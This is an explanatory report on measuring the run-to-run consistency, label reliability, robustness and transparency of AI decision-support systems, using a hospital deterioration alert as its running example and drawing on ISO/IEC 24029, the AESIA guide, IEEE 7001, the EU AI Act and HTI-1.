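Conventional software like the hospital alert calculates the same score whenever it gets the same record, but language models often don't. Suppose a language model reads nurses' notes and catches 400 of 500 deteriorating patients, or 80%. It might catch the same 400 every time, or it might have an 80% chance of catching each patient on each run. In the first case, a second run would catch no additional patients. In the second, if the runs are independent, running the model twice and alerting on either result would raise sensitivity to 96%, though with more false alerts.

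Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task. The result is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An 80% success rate gives 0.36. Across five runs per task, consistency was low for all 15 models, even where the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness, because rounding differences and server load can still change an answer.

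In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the consistency of models' advice varies with the task and the definition of "the same answer". Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked models 150 questions about breathing problems twice in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent clinical advice for 94.0% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 89.3% and Grok 4.1 for 84.7%. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tested computer security advice by running each of 270 prompts ten times. All ten answers were consistent for 97.4% of prompts with Llama 4, 97.0% with GPT 5.5, 94.4% with Gemini 3.1, 92.2% with Claude 4.7 and 89.6% with Qwen 3. Two answers from Claude 4.7 contradicted each other on what a secure web connection guarantees, although both scored at least 9 for quality.

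Agreement is lower under stricter comparisons. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times each in April 2026. They listed the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added, then measured the overlap between two answers as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged about 0.65 for GPT-5.3 and 0.6 for GPT-5.4. A lower overlap doesn't necessarily mean contradictory advice, since one answer may just mention an extra test. They also found that answers from the ChatGPT website differed systematically from those from OpenAI's programming interface. A hospital should therefore test the product its staff will use, with the same settings.

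Other researchers use *kappa* (κ), which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Newer model versions do not appear to be consistently more repeatable. Repeatability can be measured with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is no better than chance. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, a 2025 test of cancer treatment recommendations, the median kappa across patients was 0.51 for three runs of GPT-4. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology*, from January 2026, reports 0.84 for GPT-4, 0.97 for o3 and 0.67 for GPT-5. Kopka and colleagues also found no clear trend, with 0.97 for GPT-4.5 in April 2025, 0.65 for GPT-5 with reasoning in October 2025, and 0.85 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning in January 2026.

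A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so staff learn little about whether an answer is correct by asking twice and getting the same result. The same GPT-5.2 got 217 of its 450 answers wrong, and 216 of those errors recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that the small model Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers when researchers reworded medical questions, but was the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found no significant difference in ChatGPT-4's repeatability between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases for four of five prompt styles.

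Combining answers from repeated runs can improve accuracy, depending on the rule used. Kopka and colleagues gained 4 percentage points of accuracy on average by taking the least urgent of ten answers, because most errors were over-cautious. A majority vote did not improve accuracy. Taking the least urgent answer is risky, though, because a single run that misjudges an emergency is enough to miss it, and GPT-5 misjudged emergencies in 2 or 3 of 20 runs.

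Evaluators should compare results case by case when instructions are reworded or software is updated, because overall accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, and found large differences between models. But this ratio stays at 1 if a rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and corrects ten others. For an update, suppose a new version of the hospital alert catches 410 of the 500 patients, up from 400. It catches 40 whom the old version missed and misses 30 whom the old version caught. McNemar's test, one of those in TS 4213, uses only these 70 patients. The test statistic is (40 − 30)² / 70, or about 1.4, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The improvement could easily be due to chance, while nurses who had learned what the old version could catch now face 30 unfamiliar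 misses.

Users may not know that a model has been updated. Xiao and colleagues could check only the model name on each website, so they don't attribute the differences between their two rounds to randomness alone.

### When experts disagree

Every accuracy figure compares the system's output with a *reference label*, the answer that the tester treats as correct. The hospital's labels come from recorded events, but even an emergency transfer to intensive care depends on a doctor's judgement and on whether a bed is free. A label such as "needed urgent review" depends entirely on judgement. TS 4213 recommends a strong reference, suggests kappa for measuring how well annotators agree on it, and warns that annotators in medicine can differ significantly.

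High raw agreement can hide doubtful labels. Suppose two doctors read all 10,000 records and each marks 500 patients as having needed urgent review, but only 250 patients are on both lists. The doctors agree on 95% of records, but chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.47. Software that reproduced the first doctor's labels perfectly would have a sensitivity of 50% against the second doctor's. A confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it accounts for chance in which patients were sampled, not for doubtful labels.

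Testers usually settle disagreements between experts before they score a system. In the study by Kopka and colleagues, two physicians rated each case separately and discussed differences until they agreed. This gives each case one label but hides how close the decision was. Xiao and colleagues removed questions for which their panel could not establish a stable reference answer, so their results describe the clearer questions. Patients and nurses may most want help with the unclear ones. For the questions they kept, they accepted a range of answers where more than one was clinically reasonable, which seems better than forcing a single label. Testers could also score the system against each expert separately and compare the results with how well the experts agree with one another.

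Some questions may not have a single correct label. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, ran five models three times on 60 cases. GPT-5 gave the same recommendation every time in 95% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 59 cases with valid answers. Each model would look reliable to someone who used only that one, but agreement between the five was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55.

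Labels can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. When they dropped those tasks, accuracy rose and calibration improved markedly, because a correct answer given with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. NIST suggests using estimated question difficulty to find suspect questions. The hospital could reread the records where the alert contradicts the label with the highest confidence. It should also reread a random sample of the other records, since correcting only the labels that count against the software would inflate its score.

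## How is robustness measured?

A robustness test changes the records, or the conditions in which the software runs, and measures how the output responds, whereas an accuracy test uses the records as they are. The main international guidance on robustness tests is the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which deals with neural networks. These are models made of layers of simple calculating units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units.

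The series has three parts. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that surveys the available methods, including *empirical* methods, which rely on observation and expert judgement. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full international standard on *formal* methods, which prove a statement about every change within stated limits. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a draft standard on *statistical* methods, which test changes on a sample of records and count the results. ISO/IEC closed voting on this draft on 28 April 2026, and its catalogue lists the draft as still under development.

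Part 3 contains no pass marks. The organisation has to set its own threshold before the test and justify it in its documentation. A supplier could pass by setting a very lenient threshold, so a buyer should ask for the threshold as well as the result.

### Four properties

Parts 2 and 3 divide robustness into four properties. To write them as conditions, let f(x) be the alert's score for a patient record x, and let R be the set of changed versions of x that the tester wants to allow for. R might contain every version in which the heart rate is wrong by up to 10 beats a minute.

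| Property | Question | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | Does the output stay the same? | The alert is on for x′ if and only if it is on for x, for every x′ in R |
| Sensitivity | How far can the output move? | −c ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ c for every x′ in R, where c is the permitted change |
| Relevance | Do the right inputs matter most? | impact of input i on f(x) > impact of input j, wherever experts rank i above j |
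| Reachability | Can a series of steps lead to a given state? | To show safety: no possible sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ enters the unsafe set U |

A tester can check whether the alert stays the same within a chosen R, or look for the largest R in which it does. The test only makes sense where similar inputs should give similar outputs.

"Sensitivity" in this series is unrelated to the hospital alert's sensitivity, which is the 80% of deteriorating patients it catches, so "output sensitivity" would be a clearer name. AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, whose doses have to stay within the manufacturer's limits. ISO/IEC's definition in Part 2 is confusing because it describes sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies, but a note adds that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output after an informative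 change. The 2022 draft said the opposite, so the published note is probably an editing error.

Relevance analysis ranks a model's inputs by their effect on its output. Doctors could use it to check that a patient's oxygen level affects the score more than the make of the monitor. ISO/IEC warn that the analysis applies to one input record at a time and that people have to interpret it, so generalising from a few patients amplifies the interpreters' biases. AESIA notes that two valid models may rank the same inputs differently, and recommends deciding before comparing models how to settle any differences, for example by a vote.

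Reachability applies to software that acts repeatedly on its surroundings. Each dose from the insulin pump could be within the limits, but a series of doses could still bring the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The ward alert doesn't act on the patient directly, so a reachability test would need a model of what nurses do after each alert. Reachability is therefore less useful for decision support than the other three properties.

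### One patient or all patients

A robustness property can be local or global. A *local* property concerns changes to one test input. In ISO/IEC's example, a network that correctly recognises a picture of a car should still recognise it after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Showing this for one picture does not establish it for others. A *global* property covers every valid input.

An alert cannot be globally stable unless it ignores its inputs, because some possible patient is always just above the threshold, where a tiny change in a reading turns the alert off. Output sensitivity is a better global requirement, since a limit on how far the score can move may hold for every patient.

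ISO/IEC note that global properties are easier to specify when each input has a meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions. They are also easier to specify for the ward alert, since a hospital can state a valid range for heart rate but not for one pixel of a scan. AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness.

### One alert, two methods

Suppose a simplified ward alert uses only heart rate and blood pressure. Its score rises by 0.5 for every increase of 20 beats a minute in heart rate and falls by 0.25 for every increase of 20 mmHg in blood pressure. One patient's score is 0.3 above the alert threshold. Could measurement errors turn the alert off?

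A formal method looks for the worst case. The score falls furthest when the heart rate reads too low and the blood pressure too high. If each reading can be wrong by up to ε units, the largest possible fall is:

0.5ε + 0.25ε = 0.75ε

The alert stays on as long as 0.75ε is less than 0.3, so each error has to be smaller than 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 units, or 8 beats a minute and 8 mmHg. This proof covers infinitely many combinations of errors, and none of them has to be tested.

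A statistical method draws errors at random and recalculates the score. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 units in either direction, with all errors equally likely, the possible pairs of errors form a square with an area of 1. The pairs that turn off the alert form a right triangle in one corner, with legs of 0.15 and 0.3. Its area is 0.0225, so about 2.25% of random pairs turn off the alert. The chance that none of 100 independent draws does so is 0.9775¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

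| Largest error in each reading | Largest fall in the score | Random errors that flip the alert | Chance that 100 draws find no flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.39 | 0.293 | None | 100% |
| 0.41 | 0.308 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 0.45 | 0.338 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 2.25% | 10% |

With errors of up to 0.41 units, 100 draws will almost certainly miss the flips and make the alert look stable. By the rule of three, a tester who finds no flips in 100 draws can claim only that the flip rate is below about 3%. A flip rate of 0.03% is probably tolerable on a ward if the errors are random, but an attacker who can alter the readings needs only one combination that flips the alert.

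The limit of 0.4 units is local, meaning that it applies to a particular patient. For a patient whose score is only 0.03 above the threshold, the limit is 0.04 units, which is less than one heartbeat a minute. The formula 0.75ε is global because it limits the change in score for every patient.

### How to prove something about a neural network

The proof was easy because a linear score always has its worst case at a corner of the square. A neural network's score isn't linear, so checking the corners isn't enough. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit has two modes. Fifty such units have up to 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) combinations of modes, and the worst case could be in any of them. Part 1 describes three ways to deal with this.

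A *solver* treats the network as a set of equations and constraints. The tester adds the permitted changes and the statement "the alert is off", then uses the solver to check whether any input satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the alert is stable. According to AESIA, some common types of unit are too complex to encode exactly, so solvers have to approximate them.

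*Optimisation* searches for the lowest score that the permitted changes can produce. If a cautious lower limit on that score is above the threshold, the alert stays on. If the limit is too loose to show whether the alert stays on, the program can use *branch and bound*, which splits the set of changes into smaller parts and calculates a tighter limit for each one.

*Abstract interpretation* follows a range of inputs through the network at once, using simple shapes guaranteed to contain every possible value. The simplest shape is a box, which records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. AESIA's guide describes boxes as fast enough to handle millions of neurons a second but too imprecise to verify robustness. More elaborate shapes, such as *zonotopes*, also track how the quantities depend on each other, but they require more computation.

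Box analysis can fail on the simplified alert. Suppose the software calculates the same score in two steps, first adding 0.5 × heart rate and 0.25 × blood pressure, then subtracting 0.5 × blood pressure. Suppose also that each reading can be wrong by up to 0.25 units, within the proven limit of 0.4. The sum in the first step can fall by 0.1875, and the amount subtracted can rise by 0.125. Box analysis adds these to get a possible fall of 0.3125, just over the margin of 0.3, so it can't rule out a flip.

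The two extremes can't occur together, because one needs a low blood pressure reading and the other a high one. Branch and bound solves the problem with a single split. If the reading is too low or correct, the score falls by at most 0.1875, and if it is too high, by at most 0.25. Both are below 0.3, which completes the proof.

ISO/IEC explain that a formal method can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Inconclusive answers are easy to misreport. If a supplier reports "no counterexample for 400 patients", the verifier may have proved stability for all 400, or for only 100 with the other 300 undecided. A buyer therefore needs to know how many patients had each result.

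*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none if it runs out of time or can't decide, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, up from eight teams a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 tools were tested on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines quickly computed bounds on a network's output with branch and bound.

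Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof depends on the verifier being correct, and a faulty proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. This is a practical concern. The developers of vibecheck, the tool that came second, built it with an AI coding agent over two months. Another entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds if sampling and optimisation find no violation, a result its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. The competition includes two benchmarks that test the verifiers themselves.

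A proof may also fail to hold for the running software because many verifiers use exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues found that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of how the network is run. They now check every counterexample with fixed software versions, and they do not count one that is valid only within a tolerance of 0.0001 against another tool's proof. Differences this small hardly matter on a ward, but moving a network to different hardware can change its arithmetic more substantially, so Part 3 recommends checking the thresholds again afterwards.

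### Statistical tests, step by step

ISO/IEC set out a procedure for statistical tests in the draft of Part 3. For the ward alert, it would look like this:

1. Describe the *domain*, meaning the inputs for which the system is designed. Here that might be adults on general wards, with a valid range for each reading.
2. List the changes to test. The hospital can work down from the domain (what could go wrong with each sensor?) or up from failures that staff have already seen.
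3. Set a threshold for each change and justify it.
4. Collect or create test data with and without each change.
5. Test each change separately where possible, then in realistic combinations, such as a loose oxygen sensor while laboratory results are late.
6. Compare the results with the thresholds, and repeat the test during use at intervals that depend on the risk.

A robustness result means different things depending on whether the test conditions fall within the system's intended use. *In-domain* tests cover unusual conditions within that use, such as a noisy sensor on a general ward. *Out-of-domain* tests cover conditions outside it, such as use with children or on a ward with a very different mix of patients. ISO/IEC gives the example of speech software designed for the German spoken in Germany. Testing it on Austrian speakers doesn't make it suitable for them, but it does show users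 what will happen if they use it that way.

The draft has two main kinds of measure. A *performance drop* is the difference in a result, such as the share of cases detected, between normal and changed conditions. A *failure rate* is the share of individual tests in which the output breaks a stated rule, such as "the alert stays the same".

These measures can give different results. Suppose the hospital deletes the laboratory results of its 500 deteriorating patients. The alert now misses 40 patients it caught before and catches 15 it missed. It therefore catches 375 patients instead of 400, a performance drop of 5 percentage points. But its output changed for 55 patients, a failure rate of 11%. If the threshold for each measure were 6%, the system would pass on performance drop but fail on failure rate.

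The failure rate depends only on whether the output changed, so the hospital can calculate it for patients whose outcome is unknown. But an alert that never goes off would pass both kinds of test, so reports need to include the ordinary accuracy figures alongside both measures.

Simple random draws are inefficient when failures are rare, and Part 3 describes more efficient ways to search for them. One is *multi-level splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, if a flip happens once in 10,000 draws, a tester might estimate how often the score falls a quarter of the way to the threshold, then how often scores that get that far fall halfway, and so on. If each of four steps has a probability of 1 in 10, multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000, and estimating them takes far fewer draws. Such methods can find counterexamples anywhere in the input space but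 can't prove there are none.

The draft also includes measures that are harder to interpret, such as estimates of the smallest change that would alter a decision, or of how sharply the network's output curves. ISO/IEC recommend using these estimates only to compare networks with each other. The draft also treats low uncertainty in a model's predictions as a sign of robustness, which seems unwise as a general rule because a model can be confidently wrong.

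Empirical methods add human judgement. A hospital could disconnect a sensor in a simulation room and ask experienced nurses whether the software's response was acceptable, then repeat this in other scenarios. ISO/IEC count field trials among these methods. They warn that results may not be reproducible because the methods include subjective assessments, and say that it is usually necessary to combine statistical and empirical methods.

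### The Spanish guide

AESIA's December 2025 guide applies the ISO/IEC methods to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its two examples are software that detects false police reports and software that ranks employees for promotion.

AESIA's test of the police software measures output sensitivity by replacing 5% of the words in each report with random words from a broad Spanish list. In a 200-word report, that is ten words. The guide sets no limit on how many reports may then change category.

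Random replacement also makes the results hard to interpret. A changed verdict is a sign of fragility if a word was replaced with a near-synonym, but it may be correct if the replacement removed the word "not" and so changed the report's meaning. Part 3 gives examples of tests with clearer expected results, taken from a method called CheckList. Swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to a social media post, should not change the output. In software that detects the mood of a text, adding a positive phrase should not noticeably lower the software's confidence that the text is positive. For police reports, typing errors and changes of street name would be more informative than random words.

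AESIA supplements the test with what it calls an incomplete formal method. The provider counts how often certain words appear in a control group of reports, constructs a function that classifies all of those reports correctly, and compares the AI system's predictions with the function's. This can reveal surprising disagreements, but it isn't a formal method in the ISO/IEC sense because it doesn't prove anything about a range of inputs. The function is also a classifier, and it could make the same mistakes as the AI system.

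For the promotion software, AESIA accepts that no suitable formal method is available. The provider sets thresholds for reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance, prepares separate data for each, and combines statistical and empirical tests. The provider then analyses the results with the area under the ROC curve and *lift*, which compares a model with random selection. The hospital alert has a lift of about 6, because 30% of its alerts are right and 5% of all patients deteriorate.

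Like these two, most of the metrics in the guide's annex measure accuracy. They include kappa, average and maximum errors, and several ways to combine true and false positives. They measure robustness only when a tester calculates them both with and without a change. For example, a lift of 6 on ordinary records doesn't show how well a system performs when laboratory results are missing.

Some of AESIA's other advice calls for caution. SQuaRE is the name of the ISO/IEC software quality series, but the guide's glossary explains it as a method of semi-quantitative risk assessment. The guide also suggests ethical software licences as a way to guarantee robustness. A licence sets conditions for using software, and attaching one doesn't require any testing.

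### Stopping safely

A robust system can also detect when it should not give an answer. The AI Act mentions fail-safe plans, which let a system interrupt its operation when something is wrong or it is outside set limits. AESIA recommends that the system first alert the people responsible, then shut down automatically if they don't respond within a period the provider has established as safe. People should be able to intervene at any time, and designers should look for "benign" failures that prevent worse ones.

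In the promotion example, the system responds more mildly to missing data by listing employees about whom it has less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps. It can also produce a second ranking that uses estimates for the missing information. For the police software, AESIA recommends running copies in several data centres, so that a failure at one doesn't interrupt the service.

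Automatic shutdown could be dangerous on a ward if nobody notices it. While the software is working, the absence of an alert is reassuring because about 99% of patients without one stay stable, but staff can't infer anything from it once the software has stopped. A safe design would show "no score available" on the screen, and the hospital would need a plan for checking the affected patients by hand.

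ISO and IEC allow a system to achieve robustness by handing over to a person, in which case testers assess how well it detects when to hand over. The hospital could disconnect the oxygen sensor in 200 simulated cases and count how often the warning appears. It should also count false warnings, since a system that constantly warns instead of giving a score is safe but useless.

### Do the tested changes resemble real ones?

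A proof of robustness for one patient does not apply to the next. AESIA's approach is to run local tests across enough of the domain to find its weak areas. A hospital can also combine proof with sampling. Suppose a verifier proves that 340 of last year's 400 true alerts would stay on if each reading were wrong by up to 5 beats per minute or 5 mmHg. That is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 88% if next year's patients are similar. The interval reflects chance in which patients were sampled, since each individual result is certain.

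Global proofs are becoming easier to specify. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve running the same network more than once, which a tester needs to do to compare any two patients. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version can express such properties, and that the tools could handle most of the benchmarks written in it.

It is harder to know whether the tested changes are realistic. In the simplified alert, 2.25% of errors of up to 0.5 units cause a flip if both readings are wrong at random. But if a faulty cuff always reads 10 mmHg too high, which is within the same limits, 15% of random heart rate errors turn off the alert. A statistical test that assumed random errors in both readings would then underestimate the problem by a factor of almost seven. The proof for errors below 0.4 units would still hold, because it covers every pattern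 of errors in that range, but it is of little use if real faults are larger.

ISO/IEC acknowledge in Part 1 that no general method exists for assessing whether a dataset is relevant, and that the assessment often depends on human judgement. In Part 3 they give examples of realistic changes, such as interference from power lines in heart recordings. The most convincing source of such changes would be the hospital's own records of sensor faults. Testers could replay these faults on other patients' data, though they would miss any faults that nobody had noticed.

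### Other software and language models

The series covers only neural networks, and many decision support systems use simpler models, such as the simplified alert, which is just a weighted sum. This limits formal claims of conformity more than testing, because the conditions for stability and output sensitivity work for any software that turns inputs into a score. AESIA also applies stability to decision trees and rule-based systems. The German standards institute, DIN (2020), has published a robustness specification for AI in general, with separate requirements for attacks and for ordinary data corruption. Suppliers of simpler models could use the same tests and would often find proofs easier.

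Network size is a more serious limit. In Part 2, ISO/IEC state that formal methods apply to all types of neural network but can have trouble with large ones. Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem. The competition's networks ranged from 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million, and the one for classifying sentences had about 4,000. Even when a competition includes a large network, the tools may not be able to answer every question about it. Large language models have billions of parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that solvers and abstract interpretation so far work only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

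Text is harder to test than numbers because there is no agreed mathematical definition of "a note with the same meaning", whereas a tester can define "up to 10 beats too low" exactly. The number of variants is also enormous. If a tester changes five words in a 100-word nursing note and has 1,000 possible replacements for each, there are about 7.5 × 10²² possible notes.

Some narrower properties of large language models can already be proved. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's answer to one fixed prompt meets a given condition. Their program explores the possible answers, starting with the most likely, and adds up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail. If answers with a total probability of 90% pass, 4% fail and 6% remain unexplored, the true probability of passing is between 90% and 96%. They tested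 five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, the program identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method that also gave guarantees.

This technique needs the model's probability for every possible next word. These probabilities are available to anyone for a model with public weights and to the developer of a closed model, but usually not to a hospital that uses a closed model over the internet. Each misspelled version of a nursing note would also be a new prompt that needs its own calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues handle large sets of prompts by sampling them. They estimated, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the hostile contexts in their chosen set made each model risky on each task. A hospital could similarly sample notes with realistic errors, which would give it a guaranteed result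 for each sampled note and a statistical estimate for the rest.

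## What must a transparent system disclose, and to whom?

Few hospitals can test software for accuracy and robustness before they buy it. They rely on what the supplier discloses, which standards cover under "transparency". ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), standard 12792, explains transparency as the property that stakeholders receive relevant information about a system. In practice people use the word for four different things:

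- *Documentation* describes the system in general, such as the hospital alert's purpose, test results and known faults.
- *Notice* informs people that AI is in use, for example through a line in a leaflet for patients.
- *Explanation* gives the reasons for one output, such as the readings that raised one patient's score.
- *Access* lets auditors, regulators and investigators examine logs, test data or the model.

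A supplier can provide any of these without the others. For example, an alert system might come with a 100-page manual but no way for anyone to find out why it did not go off on a particular night.

Transparency standards and legal rules differ in what they cover. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies information about AI systems, and IEEE 7001-2021 grades transparency separately for each audience. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, and the US rule HTI-1 covers predictive tools in health records software.

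| | Documentation | Notice | Explanation | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ISO/IEC 12792** | Main subject | No separate heading | No separate heading | A heading for access to internal elements |
| **IEEE 7001** | For users and certifiers | For the public | For users | For certifiers, investigators and lawyers |
| **AI Act** | For organisations that use a system | For some affected people | For some affected people | For authorities |
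| **HTI-1** | For users | No | No | No |

### ISO/IEC 12792: a shared set of headings

ISO/IEC 12792 sorts information into four levels:

- *Context* covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices. For the alert, this could include the extra work that false alerts create for nurses.
- *System* covers intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, logging, validation and comparison with alternatives.
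- *Model* covers the type of technology, the inputs it uses, how the developer built it and how correct its results are.
- *Dataset* covers where the data came from, its biases, and how the developer prepared and maintains it.

*Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), a draft of the standard, explains that datasets have their own level partly because developers reuse them. A supplier that built two alerts from the same hospital records could document those records once.

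The standard defines the pieces of information and explains why they matter to different readers, but using its headings does not commit a supplier to any particular amount of detail. Under "functional limitations", one supplier could describe every fault it had found and another could write "none known". The headings would still help a hospital compare the two documents and notice the difference.

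ISO/IEC intend the taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards. The draft European standard prEN 18229-2, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, would add requirements but is not specific to any sector. NIST is working on public documentation of AI models and datasets, one of two topics in a project to speed up standards work. According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and submits an advanced version, the "zero draft", to a formal standards body. NIST is still turning its outline into a draft, so suppliers can't yet claim to follow that draft. A document about models and datasets may also leave out facts about a particular ward, such as who answers the alerts at night.

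### IEEE 7001: grading by audience

IEEE 7001 defines five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It has a scale for each, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which covers robots and also software such as medical diagnosis and loan recommendation systems. Each level requires a particular feature, and the assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has it.

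Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two scales, worded for robots, so applying them to a ward alert takes some interpretation. Suppose the alert comes with a manual, and its screen lists the three readings that contributed most to a patient's score. Its log records each alert and the nurse's response, but not the readings or the scores.

| Level | Feature for the nurse | Present? | Feature for the investigator | Present? |
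| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Manual on behaviour in different circumstances | Yes | Recording that can replay the events before an accident | No |
| 2 | Manual in the form of an interactive simulation | No | Time-stamped log of inputs, user commands and outputs | No |
| 3 | Answer to "why did you just do that?" | Yes | Log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions | No |
| 4 | Answer to "what would you do if … ?" | No | Log that includes the reasons for those decisions | No |
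| 5 | Not defined | – | Tools to visualise the log | No |

The alert meets user levels 1 and 3 for the nurse. An assessor should report both, because the user levels are not cumulative and "level 3" alone would suggest that the alert also has a simulation. The investigator levels are cumulative, so the alert scores 0 while its log is incomplete, even if a visualisation tool is added.

The difference matters if a patient has a cardiac arrest at 4 a.m. and the log shows no alert. The investigator can't tell whether the score stayed below the threshold, a sensor failed or the software stopped. The patient's record may not settle the question, since staff may have added or corrected results afterwards. If the software stored every score with the time and the readings used to calculate it, the investigator could reconstruct what the software did that night, and the alert would reach level 2.

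A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. The hospital alert would therefore comply because of its manual, even though the alert is useless to the investigator. Winfield and colleagues say it is misleading to state only that a system complies, and they want assessors to list the level it reaches for each audience.

They leave the choice of level to an ethical risk assessment. In their example, the maker of a hospital vacuum cleaner aims for level 3 transparency for investigators and rejects levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a hospital should probably want level 4 for an alert if its failure to go off could contribute to a death.

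According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard sets separate levels of transparency for each audience. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) supports this approach, concluding that no single design suits everyone. For example, an auditor may want an explanation to check that a system is fair to all groups, while a developer may want one to find the source of a bias.

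### Article 13: instructions for use

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. They are for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the hospital. The information has to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to the deployer. It includes:

- the provider's identity and contact details
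- the system's intended purpose
- its tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, and help with interpreting that output
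- where appropriate, performance for particular groups, and details of the input, training or test data
- changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of its first conformity assessment
- measures for human oversight
- the computing resources, maintenance and updates the system needs, and its expected lifetime
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs

For the hospital alert, the performance entry could give sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, the share of alerts that are correct (about 30%) and the prevalence used to calculate that share. It should also give sensitivity when laboratory results are missing and in any ward where the alert performs much worse than average.

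The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A busy nurse might skip a routine check because the alert has not gone off, or a doctor might use a low score to justify sending a patient home. The provider must mention such risks even if it built the alert for neither purpose.

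Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not require anyone to give patients information directly. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people significantly affected by such a decision a right to an explanation. Neither requirement applies to an alert system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

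### The American list of 31 items

The most concrete list of required disclosures came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. ONC certifies the health records software that hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, its HTI-1 rule required certified software that included a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", or pieces of information about the tool.

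Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of a predictive tool as one that supports decisions using algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data. The hospital alert fits this definition if its developer trained it on data from past patients, but not if it follows a rule that a doctor wrote by hand, such as "alert if the heart rate passes 130".

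The attributes fall into nine groups:

| Group | Attributes | What the alert's supplier would describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed and funded it, and what the score means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and its role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Unsuitable uses, such as with children, and known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data included, and how relevant they are to the ward |
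| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer looked for bias and reduced it |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the alert on other data, how, and on which patients |
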